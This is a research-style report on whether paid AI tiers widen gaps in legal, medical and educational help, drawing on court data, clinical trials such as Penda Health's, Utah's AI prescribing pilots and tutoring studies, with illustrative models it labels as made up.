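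Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints whose style resembled AI writing. These contained about 37% more legal citations per thousand words than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The flagged complaints came more often from apparent first-time filers, so the difference could be due to AI bringing in people whose claims a lawyer would have declined, rather than AI making claims weaker.

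Neither court study had data on which model or plan each person used. To isolate the effect of the tier, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a free or paid plan and follow their cases to the end.

### False citations

AI models sometimes invent court decisions, which people then cite in legal filings. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* reports that more than 60% of documented US incidents involve people without lawyers. It puts the rate at about one incident per 41,000 cases, but that counts only the invented decisions someone caught, and the 41,000 includes many cases that involved no AI.

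Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* finds that lawyers who submit filings with AI errors typically work alone or in small firms and used ChatGPT. Small firms are the most likely to face discipline, according to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*. In 2025, courts issued at least 160 orders that punished lawyers for invented material or threatened to do so. Expensive tools and large staffs don't always prevent such errors. LexBlog notes that a filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading corporate law firm, contained false citations.

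AI tools that retrieve real sources make things up less often, but they still do it. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, students' work contained 11 invented items with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent, which retrieves sources, across roughly 250 pieces of work for each tool. The preprint, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, reports that students without AI made about as many such errors as those with Vincent. But *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) reports that paid research tools from Lexis and Westlaw, tested in 2024, gave invented or unsupported information on roughly 17% to 33% of questions.

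None of these studies compares false citations on free and paid plans. Users of stronger models still need to check citations, since Fable 5.1 was more likely than Fable 5 to give a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one. Anyone can search a public archive such as CourtListener to see whether a case exists. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument takes more legal skill than most tenants have.

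### One debt claim with and without AI

Suppose a debt collector has claims against 200 people, half for $2,000 and half for $500. In each claim, 40% of the money isn't owed, perhaps because the collector counted some interest twice. Without AI, a lawsuit costs the collector $600, so it sues only over the $2,000 claims. AI cuts that cost to $200. Debtors who have AI always file a defence, which costs the collector another $250 because a lawyer has to attend a hearing.

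The table shows how much the debtors overpay in total if everyone pays what the court orders. All the numbers are made up.

| Who has strong AI | Lawsuits | Chance the court corrects the amount | Total overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 100 | 10% | $72,000 |
| Collector only | 200 | 5% | $95,000 |
| Debtors only | 100 | 60% | $32,000 |
| Both sides | 100 | 50% | $40,000 |

When only the collector has AI, the $500 claims become worth bringing, and better paperwork makes the errors harder to spot. If the debtor has it too, a $500 claim costs the collector $450 but brings in only $400 on average, so the collector drops it. In Project Deal, upgrades on both sides nearly cancelled out, but here the debtors still gain because they started with no help.

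That result depends on people using the help available. If the collector has AI and a share *u* of debtors use it too, the total overpaid is

100 × ($950 − $450 × *u*),

as long as the collector still finds the small claims worthwhile, which it does until about 85% of debtors defend themselves. Debtors as a group are better off than before AI only if *u* is above 51%. If a quarter of them use it, the same share as the problems for which poor Americans seek help, they overpay $83,750. Those who don't use it also do worse than before, and some of them face a lawsuit that the collector would not previously have brought.

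A debtor can gain more from using a free model than from upgrading to a paid one. Suppose a debtor facing a well-equipped collector has a 5% chance of correcting the claim without AI, a 40% chance with a free model and a 50% chance with a top model. If a correction takes $800 off a $2,000 debt, the free model saves an average of $280, and upgrading saves another $80. That would justify a $20 plan but not a $100 one. A collector who files a thousand lawsuits can spread the cost of a $500 plan across them, at 50 cents each. An expensive tier therefore favours whoever goes to court often, even when both sides face the same price.

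Court records don't yet provide a way to test this example. Shah and Levy found that in federal courts, cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. So far, AI seems to have helped people bring claims more than defend against them. But these figures exclude state and local courts, which handle more than 90% of US civil cases, including most evictions and debt claims.

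The federal records show both sides writing more. By mid-2025, the number of court record entries in a case's first six months had risen by 38% for self-represented cases and 23% for other cases. Lawfare describes such arms races as one reason cheaper drafting may not make legal help cheaper, along with rules on who may practise law and the need for human oversight. AI as Normal Technology adds that judges can read only so fast. If the extra filings eventually slow the courts, a tenant fighting an eviction might gain time at home, while a worker suing for unpaid wages would wait longer for the money.

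## Do AI price tiers widen the gap in access to medical expertise?

Price tiers probably widen the gap in access to medical expertise less than other obstacles do. A patient who moves from a free plan to a $20 one gets a model that answers clinical questions better. But in a large trial with the public, most of the models' medical knowledge never reached people's answers. In clinics, a model can cost a few cents per patient, and getting staff to act on its advice is harder than paying for it. None of the main trials compared the health of patients given free and paid plans, so the effect of the tier has to be inferred from other evidence.

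### When patients ask a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of medical problems, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had already agreed on the answers. The researchers randomly assigned people either to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of this group used a search engine or a trusted website.

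The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone were right about where to seek care 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

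The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. Even when the models suggested a correct condition, many people didn't use it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones.

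These figures give a rough idea of what a more knowledgeable model could add. Suppose a new model always named a relevant condition when it saw the full description, but people talked to it in the same way. The share of people with a right answer would rise from about 34% to

34% × (100 / 95) = **36%**.

If people had instead kept every correct suggestion the old models made, the share would have been about 69%.

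A stronger model might also improve the conversation, for example by asking about other symptoms when someone mentions only a headache. It might give more consistent advice too. Two people in the study described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Still, the trial gives little sign that people benefited from having a better model. On their own, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%, but neither model's users differed significantly from the control group. The gap between models also narrowed among Merali's consultants. The trial took place in autumn 2024, before reasoning models were common, and participants were imagining an illness. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might be too frightened to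 do so.

### When the model itself is wrong

Judging urgency is hard for the models even when they don't have to rely on a patient's description. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature. The researchers used 60 cases written by clinicians, with 16 variations of each, and compared the chatbot's advice with the judgement of three physicians. The chatbot rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

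The chatbot did well on cases between emergencies and non-urgent ones. An emergency can only be rated too low and a non-urgent case only too high, so its errors are consistent with a tendency to choose ratings near the middle of the scale. That tendency is dangerous in an emergency, where someone told to see a doctor in a day or two could die. Clinicians wrote the cases, so vague descriptions from patients can't explain the errors.

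The conversation therefore seems to be the main bottleneck when people want to know what condition they have, but the model also limits them when they need to know how fast to act. OpenAI has since changed its models, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released to free users in May, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing information. Physicians preferred its replies to ones other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. These tests only rate the replies, though, and Bean and colleagues found that a model's good scores on medical tests didn't predict how well people did with its help.

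### What a paid plan adds

ChatGPT's health feature comes with every individual plan, including the free one. In January, OpenAI opened it to a small group from a waiting list, excluding users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*). In July, it announced that all adult users in the United States would get the feature (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data so that ChatGPT can compare a new blood test with earlier ones. OpenAI doesn't use the connected data to train its main models or target adverts.

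At launch, a patient in London couldn't get the feature at any price. In the United States, it is most useful to people who already see doctors regularly, because they have more records to connect. Someone who hasn't had a blood test in ten years can ask the same questions but gets answers that are less tailored to them.

Free and paying users get different models behind the feature. In July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health. Free users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna in August. OpenAI says every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a test of difficult health tasks, so the answers free users get have probably improved.

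*InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 recent models on medical work. The reasoning score in the table comes from 525 questions asked by clinicians and 312 diagnostic cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The overall score also includes tasks such as updating patient records and handling insurance approvals. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Cheapest individual plan with this model or its successor in chat | Reasoning | Overall |
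|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Free | 48.9 | 36.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $20 | 58.3 | 44.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $100 | 58.7 | 45.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 55.4 | 48.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $100 | 53.3 | 48.9 |

Sol scored more than nine points higher than Luna on reasoning, but Astra scored less than half a point higher than Sol. Opus scored higher than Fable on reasoning and cost about 60% less per task. A person with a difficult medical question therefore has some reason to buy a $20 plan, but hardly any to buy a $100 one.

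Even the nine points may overstate what most patients would notice, since these were professionals' questions. *InclusionMed* includes no test designed mainly for patients. It tried HealthBench, a set of more general health conversations, but dropped it because the models' scores were too similar to distinguish between the models.

Patients may also struggle to tell which answers are better. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople gave all three similar ratings. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. This is weak evidence because there were only ten lay raters, mostly young and well educated. But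 it fits Project Deal, where people didn't seem to notice when they had the worse agent, and it suggests that patients benefit from a better medical answer only if they can understand it.

### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians can describe symptoms properly and judge the advice they get, so they should avoid some of the problems patients have. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, so clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

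Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads a clinical officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice the officer can ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes the decision. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed.

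*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinical officers in each clinic access to the tool. Physicians who didn't know which officers had it rated the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 50% with it and 57% without.

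In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians judged only the written records, so some of the improvement could reflect better notes instead of better care. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A later trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers were again randomly assigned to the AI or control group. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment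 for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but not significantly, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

Recorded diagnoses and treatment plans did improve, as they had in the first study. Patients' health didn't visibly improve, perhaps partly because about 98% of them avoided treatment failure anyway, which left little to gain. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so a clinic with weaker standards might benefit more.

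### Why a cheap model isn't enough

The model in the later trial cost an average of 4 cents per patient, or about $16,000 for Penda's 400,000 visits a year. Agweyu and colleagues found that spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. A model could therefore cost nearly four times as much before its cost exceeded that saving, although the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

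An expensive reasoning model might even have worked worse for Penda. The network chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice comes too late if the officer has already explained the treatment to the patient. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. A model that reasons for several minutes would be better suited to reviewing difficult cases after hours than to a consultation that typically lasts 11 minutes.

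The bigger obstacle was getting officers to act on the alerts. In the first month of the first study, when officers had the tool and some initial training, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers individually and showed them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. Over the following weeks, the reduction was about 13%. Some of the improvement may also have come from software fixes, but none of it required buying a better model.

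The later trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified 72% of the time.

A wealthy hospital should find it easier to provide this kind of support. Penda already had electronic records, a team that monitored quality and engineers who could adapt the software. In an extreme case, the University of Texas at Austin is building a hospital around AI with $750 million in funding (HIT Consultant, 2026). A rural hospital with one or two IT staff could pay the same price per token and get much less from the model. The Kenyan studies can't show how large that difference is between American hospitals, because all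 the clinics belonged to one network.

### Free tools for doctors

Doctors can use some medical AI tools without a hospital's budget. OpenEvidence, an assistant that answers clinical questions using medical research, is free to verified clinicians and funded by advertising. OpenAI also offers verified physicians a free version of ChatGPT, according to HIT Consultant. A doctor working alone can therefore get help without a contract, but must prove they have a medical licence.

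Unlike these assistants, a product built into a hospital's records can warn a doctor who hasn't thought to ask. Penda's first version of AI Consult worked only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The next version ran automatically in every visit.

Advertising also creates a conflict of interest. A drug company gains when a doctor prescribes its product, so it will pay most to appear beside questions about conditions with expensive treatments. Even if the company has no influence over the answer, the doctor sees its ad while choosing a drug. The service also has a financial reason not to upset the companies that fund it. A hospital that pays for its own tool has interests too, such as lower drug costs, but these can conflict with a drug company's. Penda's patients spent less on antibiotics with AI Consult, and a company selling antibiotics would have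 no reason to sponsor a tool with that effect.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Patients who know which medicine they need may still be unable to get it without a prescription. Utah is testing whether AI can issue some prescriptions. In its first pilot, Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. The pilot aims to help patients who struggle with costs or can't easily see a doctor, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a guide from the law firm Dinsmore, lists the price as $4 per renewal.

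In October, Utah added pilots for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. The acne service, from Nolla Health, can start a new treatment, not just renew an old one. It starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), and can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

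Both services cost less than a $20 chatbot plan, but someone outside Utah who has a $500 plan can't get a prescription from ChatGPT. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, by the law firm Quarles, explains that most state laws assume a licensed human issues each prescription. Doctronic can operate because Utah has agreed to relax some of its rules for the pilot.

Someone also has to take responsibility for mistakes. According to Drug Topics (2026), a Doctronic physician is listed as the prescriber on every renewal, even in later phases when the software decides alone, and the company has accepted that it and its physicians are liable. Patients have no such arrangement with a general chatbot whose maker says it isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

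Supervision limits how fast these services can grow. Physicians check renewals for Doctronic's first 250 patients before the prescription goes out and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Dinsmore describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, followed by checks on about 10%. If Dinsmore is right, patients who take less common drugs could wait much longer for the faster service, because their drug class will take longer to reach 250 renewals.

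These checks can cost more than the AI. Suppose a physician's time costs $120 an hour and each check takes three minutes. Each check then costs $6, more than the $4 the patient pays for a renewal. Checking only one renewal in ten brings the average down to 60 cents per renewal. A cheaper model would barely change either figure, but the cost would fall sharply if the state allowed lighter supervision. Whether Utah is loosening supervision safely is disputed. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook".

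### Does AI narrow health gaps between groups?

Most studies of medical AI report average accuracy, which can rise while the gap between rich and poor patients grows. A few have checked whether the tools work equally well for different people. Researchers testing ChatGPT Health varied patients' race and gender and found no significant differences in its advice, according to Latest News Todays' *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*. In the later Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the tool's effect varied by age or sex.

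Equal treatment in these tests is weak evidence of equal treatment for patients the tests leave out. *InclusionMed* identified a location for 338 of its 1,034 tasks, 318 of them in the United States. Researchers have started to build tests elsewhere. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) used cases from Kenya in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. Both studies compare models' answers with those of local clinicians, but neither measures the effect on patients' health.

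A model with a good average score can also be weak for one group of patients. The inexpensive DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within a point of GPT-6.1 Sol on the overall medical index, but it scored 30 to Sol's 70 on clinicians' questions about psychiatry. Those questions are a small part of the test, so the exact gap is uncertain. But a clinic that chose the cheaper model for its overall score could give its psychiatric patients much worse help without realising it.

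AI could narrow the gap in care even if people with good access to doctors use it somewhat more, because people with poor access have more missed cases to fix. Suppose that 80% of people with good access get the right care for an illness, compared with 50% of people with poor access, and that AI advice fixes half of the missed cases among those who use it. If 40% of each group use it, the first group gains 4 percentage points (0.20 × 0.5 × 0.4) and the second gains 10 (0.50 × 0.5 × 0.4), so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. With these numbers, the gap would grow only if people with good access were more than two and a half times as likely to use AI.

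But the example assumes that people can act on the advice. If only a third of those with poor access can get the appointment or medicine the AI recommends, their gain drops to about 3 points and the gap widens slightly. Making the best model free to everyone wouldn't change that, because these patients already have the right advice but can't get the care.

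## Do AI price tiers widen gaps in education?

Students can use AI to learn a subject or to finish an assignment, and help with the assignment can get in the way of learning. Someone with a legal or medical problem usually just needs the right answer, but a student must also be able to find it later without help. Stronger models give better answers, but the one large trial that compared how much students learned with cheap and expensive models found no clear difference. Gaps in learning seem to depend more on how much students use AI, what they ask it to do and how teachers organise the work.

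### Who gets access through school

Few students seem to pay for AI themselves. At Middlebury, about one in nine students who used AI paid for any service. It is much less clear how paid use varies with family income. In a November 2026 Stanford review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues list differences in access to better tools between schools and students among the questions that still need research.

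Students don't have to pay for AI if their school buys a licence. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Edu, its version for schools and universities, is in every Estonian secondary school, and that more than 60% of the country's teachers use it each week. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) lists Estonia, Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan among the first partners in OpenAI's Education for Countries programme. The 60% figure comes from the company that sells the product. It also covers only teachers, so it doesn't show how many students use ChatGPT Edu or whether they learn more.

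School software can also cost much less than a consumer plan. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied a maths programme that included an AI tutor and cost about $15 per student a year. A $20-a-month consumer plan costs $240 a year, and intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

Software is only part of the expense of using AI in schools. In a trial in Sierra Leone, Google and its partners gave teachers five to six hours of training, supplied one device for every two students, and stationed a monitor at each school to charge the devices and fix technical problems. A wealthy school may already have the devices and technical staff, but a poor one has to pay for them before it can use even a free licence.

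Free access can also widen gaps if families have to sign up for it. Oreopoulos and Low cite research showing that advantaged families are more likely to claim optional educational resources. Using the tool in ordinary lessons avoids this problem because nobody has to sign up.

The two largest US school districts have moved to restrict students' use of generative AI. In September 2026, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that New York City had announced a ban on student use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students. Districts have little control over what students do at home, so students' access now depends more on their families. A student with a laptop and a parent's $20 plan can keep using AI, but one who had only a school computer can't. How much that student loses depends on whether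 using AI at school would have taught them anything.

### Does access raise learning?

Four recent trials had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, reports a trial in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low ran theirs in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a chatbot at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial of tools that instructors built for their own courses.

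The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. In Sierra Leone, a gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Trial | Students | How they used AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 in 12 secondary schools | In pairs, in maths lessons led by a teacher | +0.26 SD |
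| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | University classes | Through tools their instructors designed | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools | As an optional tutor during maths practice | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates | As an optional chatbot on the course website | −0.37 SD |

In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI randomly assigned 24 of 48 classrooms to use Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced each topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. About 69% of these students reached the 12-hour target. Gemini mostly responded with guiding questions, and only 2.1% of its messages gave a direct solution. The effect on test scores could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. An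 independent company wrote and marked the tests, which lessens the concern about Google's involvement.

The Tennessee trial ran for two school years. Students in randomly chosen grades practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. Their gains were about what earlier research predicts for Khan Academy without AI. This may be because students seldom used the tutor to work through the maths. In the second year, 96% of students tried it, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of that year's messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

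Students also make little use of other AI tutors. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students used a tutor for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. The programme was designed for two 30-minute sessions a week, so these averages were about 3% and 8% of the intended time.

Liu and colleagues randomly chose which instructors at Maryland would add the chatbot to their course websites. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. Student participation in online activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower in these courses, and students who used the chatbot were more likely to report asking their instructor fewer questions. Nearly three quarters of requests to the chatbot were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

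The fall in grades is less certain than the fall in participation. The −0.37 SD figure compares sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimate was −0.29 SD and not statistically significant by the usual standard. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 15 of the 30 instructors had the chatbot, so a few strict markers in that group could have affected the result. The trial across 19 universities measured learning better because students couldn't use AI on its tests, which were typically supervised pen-and-paper exams.

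Adult involvement may help explain why the results differ. Teachers planned the lessons in Sierra Leone, and instructors designed the tools in the 19-university trial, while students in Tennessee and Maryland mostly decided for themselves when to ask for help. But the trials also differ in many other ways, including age, subject and country. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, offers some further support for this explanation. In five UK schools, human tutors supervised an AI model's messages to students, who then solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students with human tutors alone.

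Walker and colleagues looked for the same kind of pattern in 52 studies, chosen from 1,686 papers because they could test cause and effect. AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when they had it produce their work, but neither use helped consistently. The review found no evidence yet on whether gains last beyond the short term.

### How better help can reduce learning

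AI can improve students' performance while they have its help but reduce their learning, meaning what they can do afterwards without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial with about a thousand high-school maths students, reported by Bastani and colleagues in 2025. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but when the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI.

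Students learn from practice partly through the effort of choosing a method, getting stuck and finding the mistake. A chatbot that supplies the solution removes that effort. A more accurate chatbot could make this worse, because students have less reason to check its answers.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a student has 20 practice problems and can solve 10 alone. They would score 50 on the exam without practising, and they gain one mark for each problem they work through, even if they get it wrong. The more they trust a model, the more answers they copy from it.

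| Help available | Answers the student copies | Homework score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 50% | 70 |
| Model that is right 70% of the time | 8 | 58% | 62 |
| Model that is right 95% of the time | 16 | 86% | 54 |

If students copy more when the help is better, a student with the better model could hand in the best homework but get the worst exam result. Nobody seems to have tested that assumption by giving students free and paid plans, but there is some evidence that students copy more when copying is easier. Walker and colleagues describe a study of an online maths platform after ChatGPT came out. Students spent less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot as text than on problems with graphs, and did worse on the text problems in supervised tests.

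A company or school can reduce the harm without buying a better model. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to guide students instead of answering for them, and Oreopoulos and Low report that exam scores did not fall with this version. The difference came from the instructions and safeguards around the model, which anyone offering a chatbot could add. Students can also ask a free assistant for hints, but only those who prefer hints to the answer will do so.

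Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. Walker and colleagues found newer studies in which US college students used one to learn unfamiliar material and then did better on tests taken without it. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam in which they were paid for good results, and found that AI tutoring improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading.

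The timing of help may also matter. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most promising results on later tests when students had to solve several problems in a row correctly and could get AI help along the way, though the gains were only marginally significant. Students in such a system have to practise the method again after getting help, so copying one answer isn't enough.

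For schoolwork, the free plan is probably good enough to do harm, since a student doesn't need Astra to copy the answer to a quadratic equation. University work is harder, so a $100 plan could tempt students to copy answers to problems that a free model would get wrong.

### Who gains most from the same tool?

In Sierra Leone, every classroom with Gemini used the Pro model, but stronger students gained more. For each extra standard deviation in a student's starting maths score, the effect was 0.195 SD larger. If that relationship is a straight line, a student one SD below average gained

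0.258 − 0.195 = **0.06 SD**,

while one SD above average gained 0.258 + 0.195, or **0.45 SD**. The gap between these two students therefore grew from 2 SD to about 2.4. Price can't explain this, because both had the same model for free. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills held weaker students back, and expect that better models won't fix this by themselves.

The Maryland chatbot seems to have hurt disadvantaged students more. Estimated losses among first-generation students, whose parents generally didn't go to university, were more than twice those of other students. Students with lower high-school grades also tended to use it more. Equal access to a tool that reduces learning can therefore widen gaps between students.

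How much students learn with AI also depends on their skill in using it. Walker and colleagues cite a study in which students who were better at writing prompts and checking the answers learned the most. If wealthier schools teach these skills and poorer ones don't, students with the same plan will learn different amounts.

Teachers' use of AI creates a similar problem. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, describes a trial in which students found AI-assisted classes less interesting and felt less motivated to learn. Walker and colleagues report that a chatbot meant to support teaching lowered achievement among students of lower-performing teachers. They suggest that teachers may need expertise to judge and adapt a chatbot's output. A district that buys a licence without training its teachers could therefore do the most harm to students of its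 weakest teachers.

Some tools do reach students who struggle. In Arizona, 6,000 middle-school students could use Goblins, an AI maths tutor that can talk through problems in English, Spanish and six other languages. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay reports that it appeared to engage students with disabilities and those still learning English. The half of students who solved at least two problems a week later scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less. This doesn't show that Goblins caused the gain, because more motivated students may have practised more. Still, being able to speak to a tutor in Spanish could help a Spanish-speaking student more than access to a model with higher benchmark scores.

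### Do expensive models teach better?

The school and university trials compared students with and without an AI tool, not students with cheaper and more expensive models, so they can't show whether a higher tier improves learning. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It recruited 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, to prepare for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam.

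Each participant took a 27-question test in maths or English, spent an hour in their assigned group and then took a second test without help. Some had a human tutor on a video call, and others chatted with one of 13 AI tutors without knowing which model it was. A control group watched videos unrelated to the exam. The AI tutors in each subject had the same instructions, so differences between them came from the model and its reasoning setting.

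The most expensive tutor, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost an average of $21.24 in computing per session. The cheapest, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, cost 7 cents, about 318 times less. The table shows students' gains with some of the tutors in percentage points, adjusted for their starting scores.

| Tutor | Average gain | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, long reasoning | 16.0 | 13.7 to 18.4 |
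| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4 to 17.9 |
| Human tutor | 14.9 | 12.4 to 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 11.8 to 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 | 11.3 to 16.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7 to 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8 to 15.4 |
| No tutoring | 7.8 | 5.8 to 9.7 |

Each question is worth 3.7 points, so students taught by Opus with long reasoning scored about two thirds of a question higher than those taught by Opus with reasoning off. The best and worst of the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects were only about one question apart, and Northcutt and colleagues detected no overall difference among the 12 (p = 0.755). Opus 5, though newer than Opus 4.8, had one of the lowest averages.

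The trial doesn't prove that the models teach equally well. Students who used GPT-5.5 Pro gained 2.6 points more than those who used Gemma, and the published ranges are wide enough that the true difference could be zero or nearly six points. A family might pay for six points if a graduate school place depended on them, but the trial gives no good reason to expect a gain that large from an expensive model.

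When experienced GRE tutors compared the AI-written lesson plans and practice problems, they tended to prefer those by Anthropic's models, especially Opus. The materials they preferred didn't clearly improve students' results, perhaps because students also need to stay engaged. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, while GPT-5.4 mini took about two. In the maths sessions, faster replies correlated with more messages, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. These correlations don't establish cause, but they suggest that long reasoning can be a drawback in a lesson, as it was in Penda's consultations.

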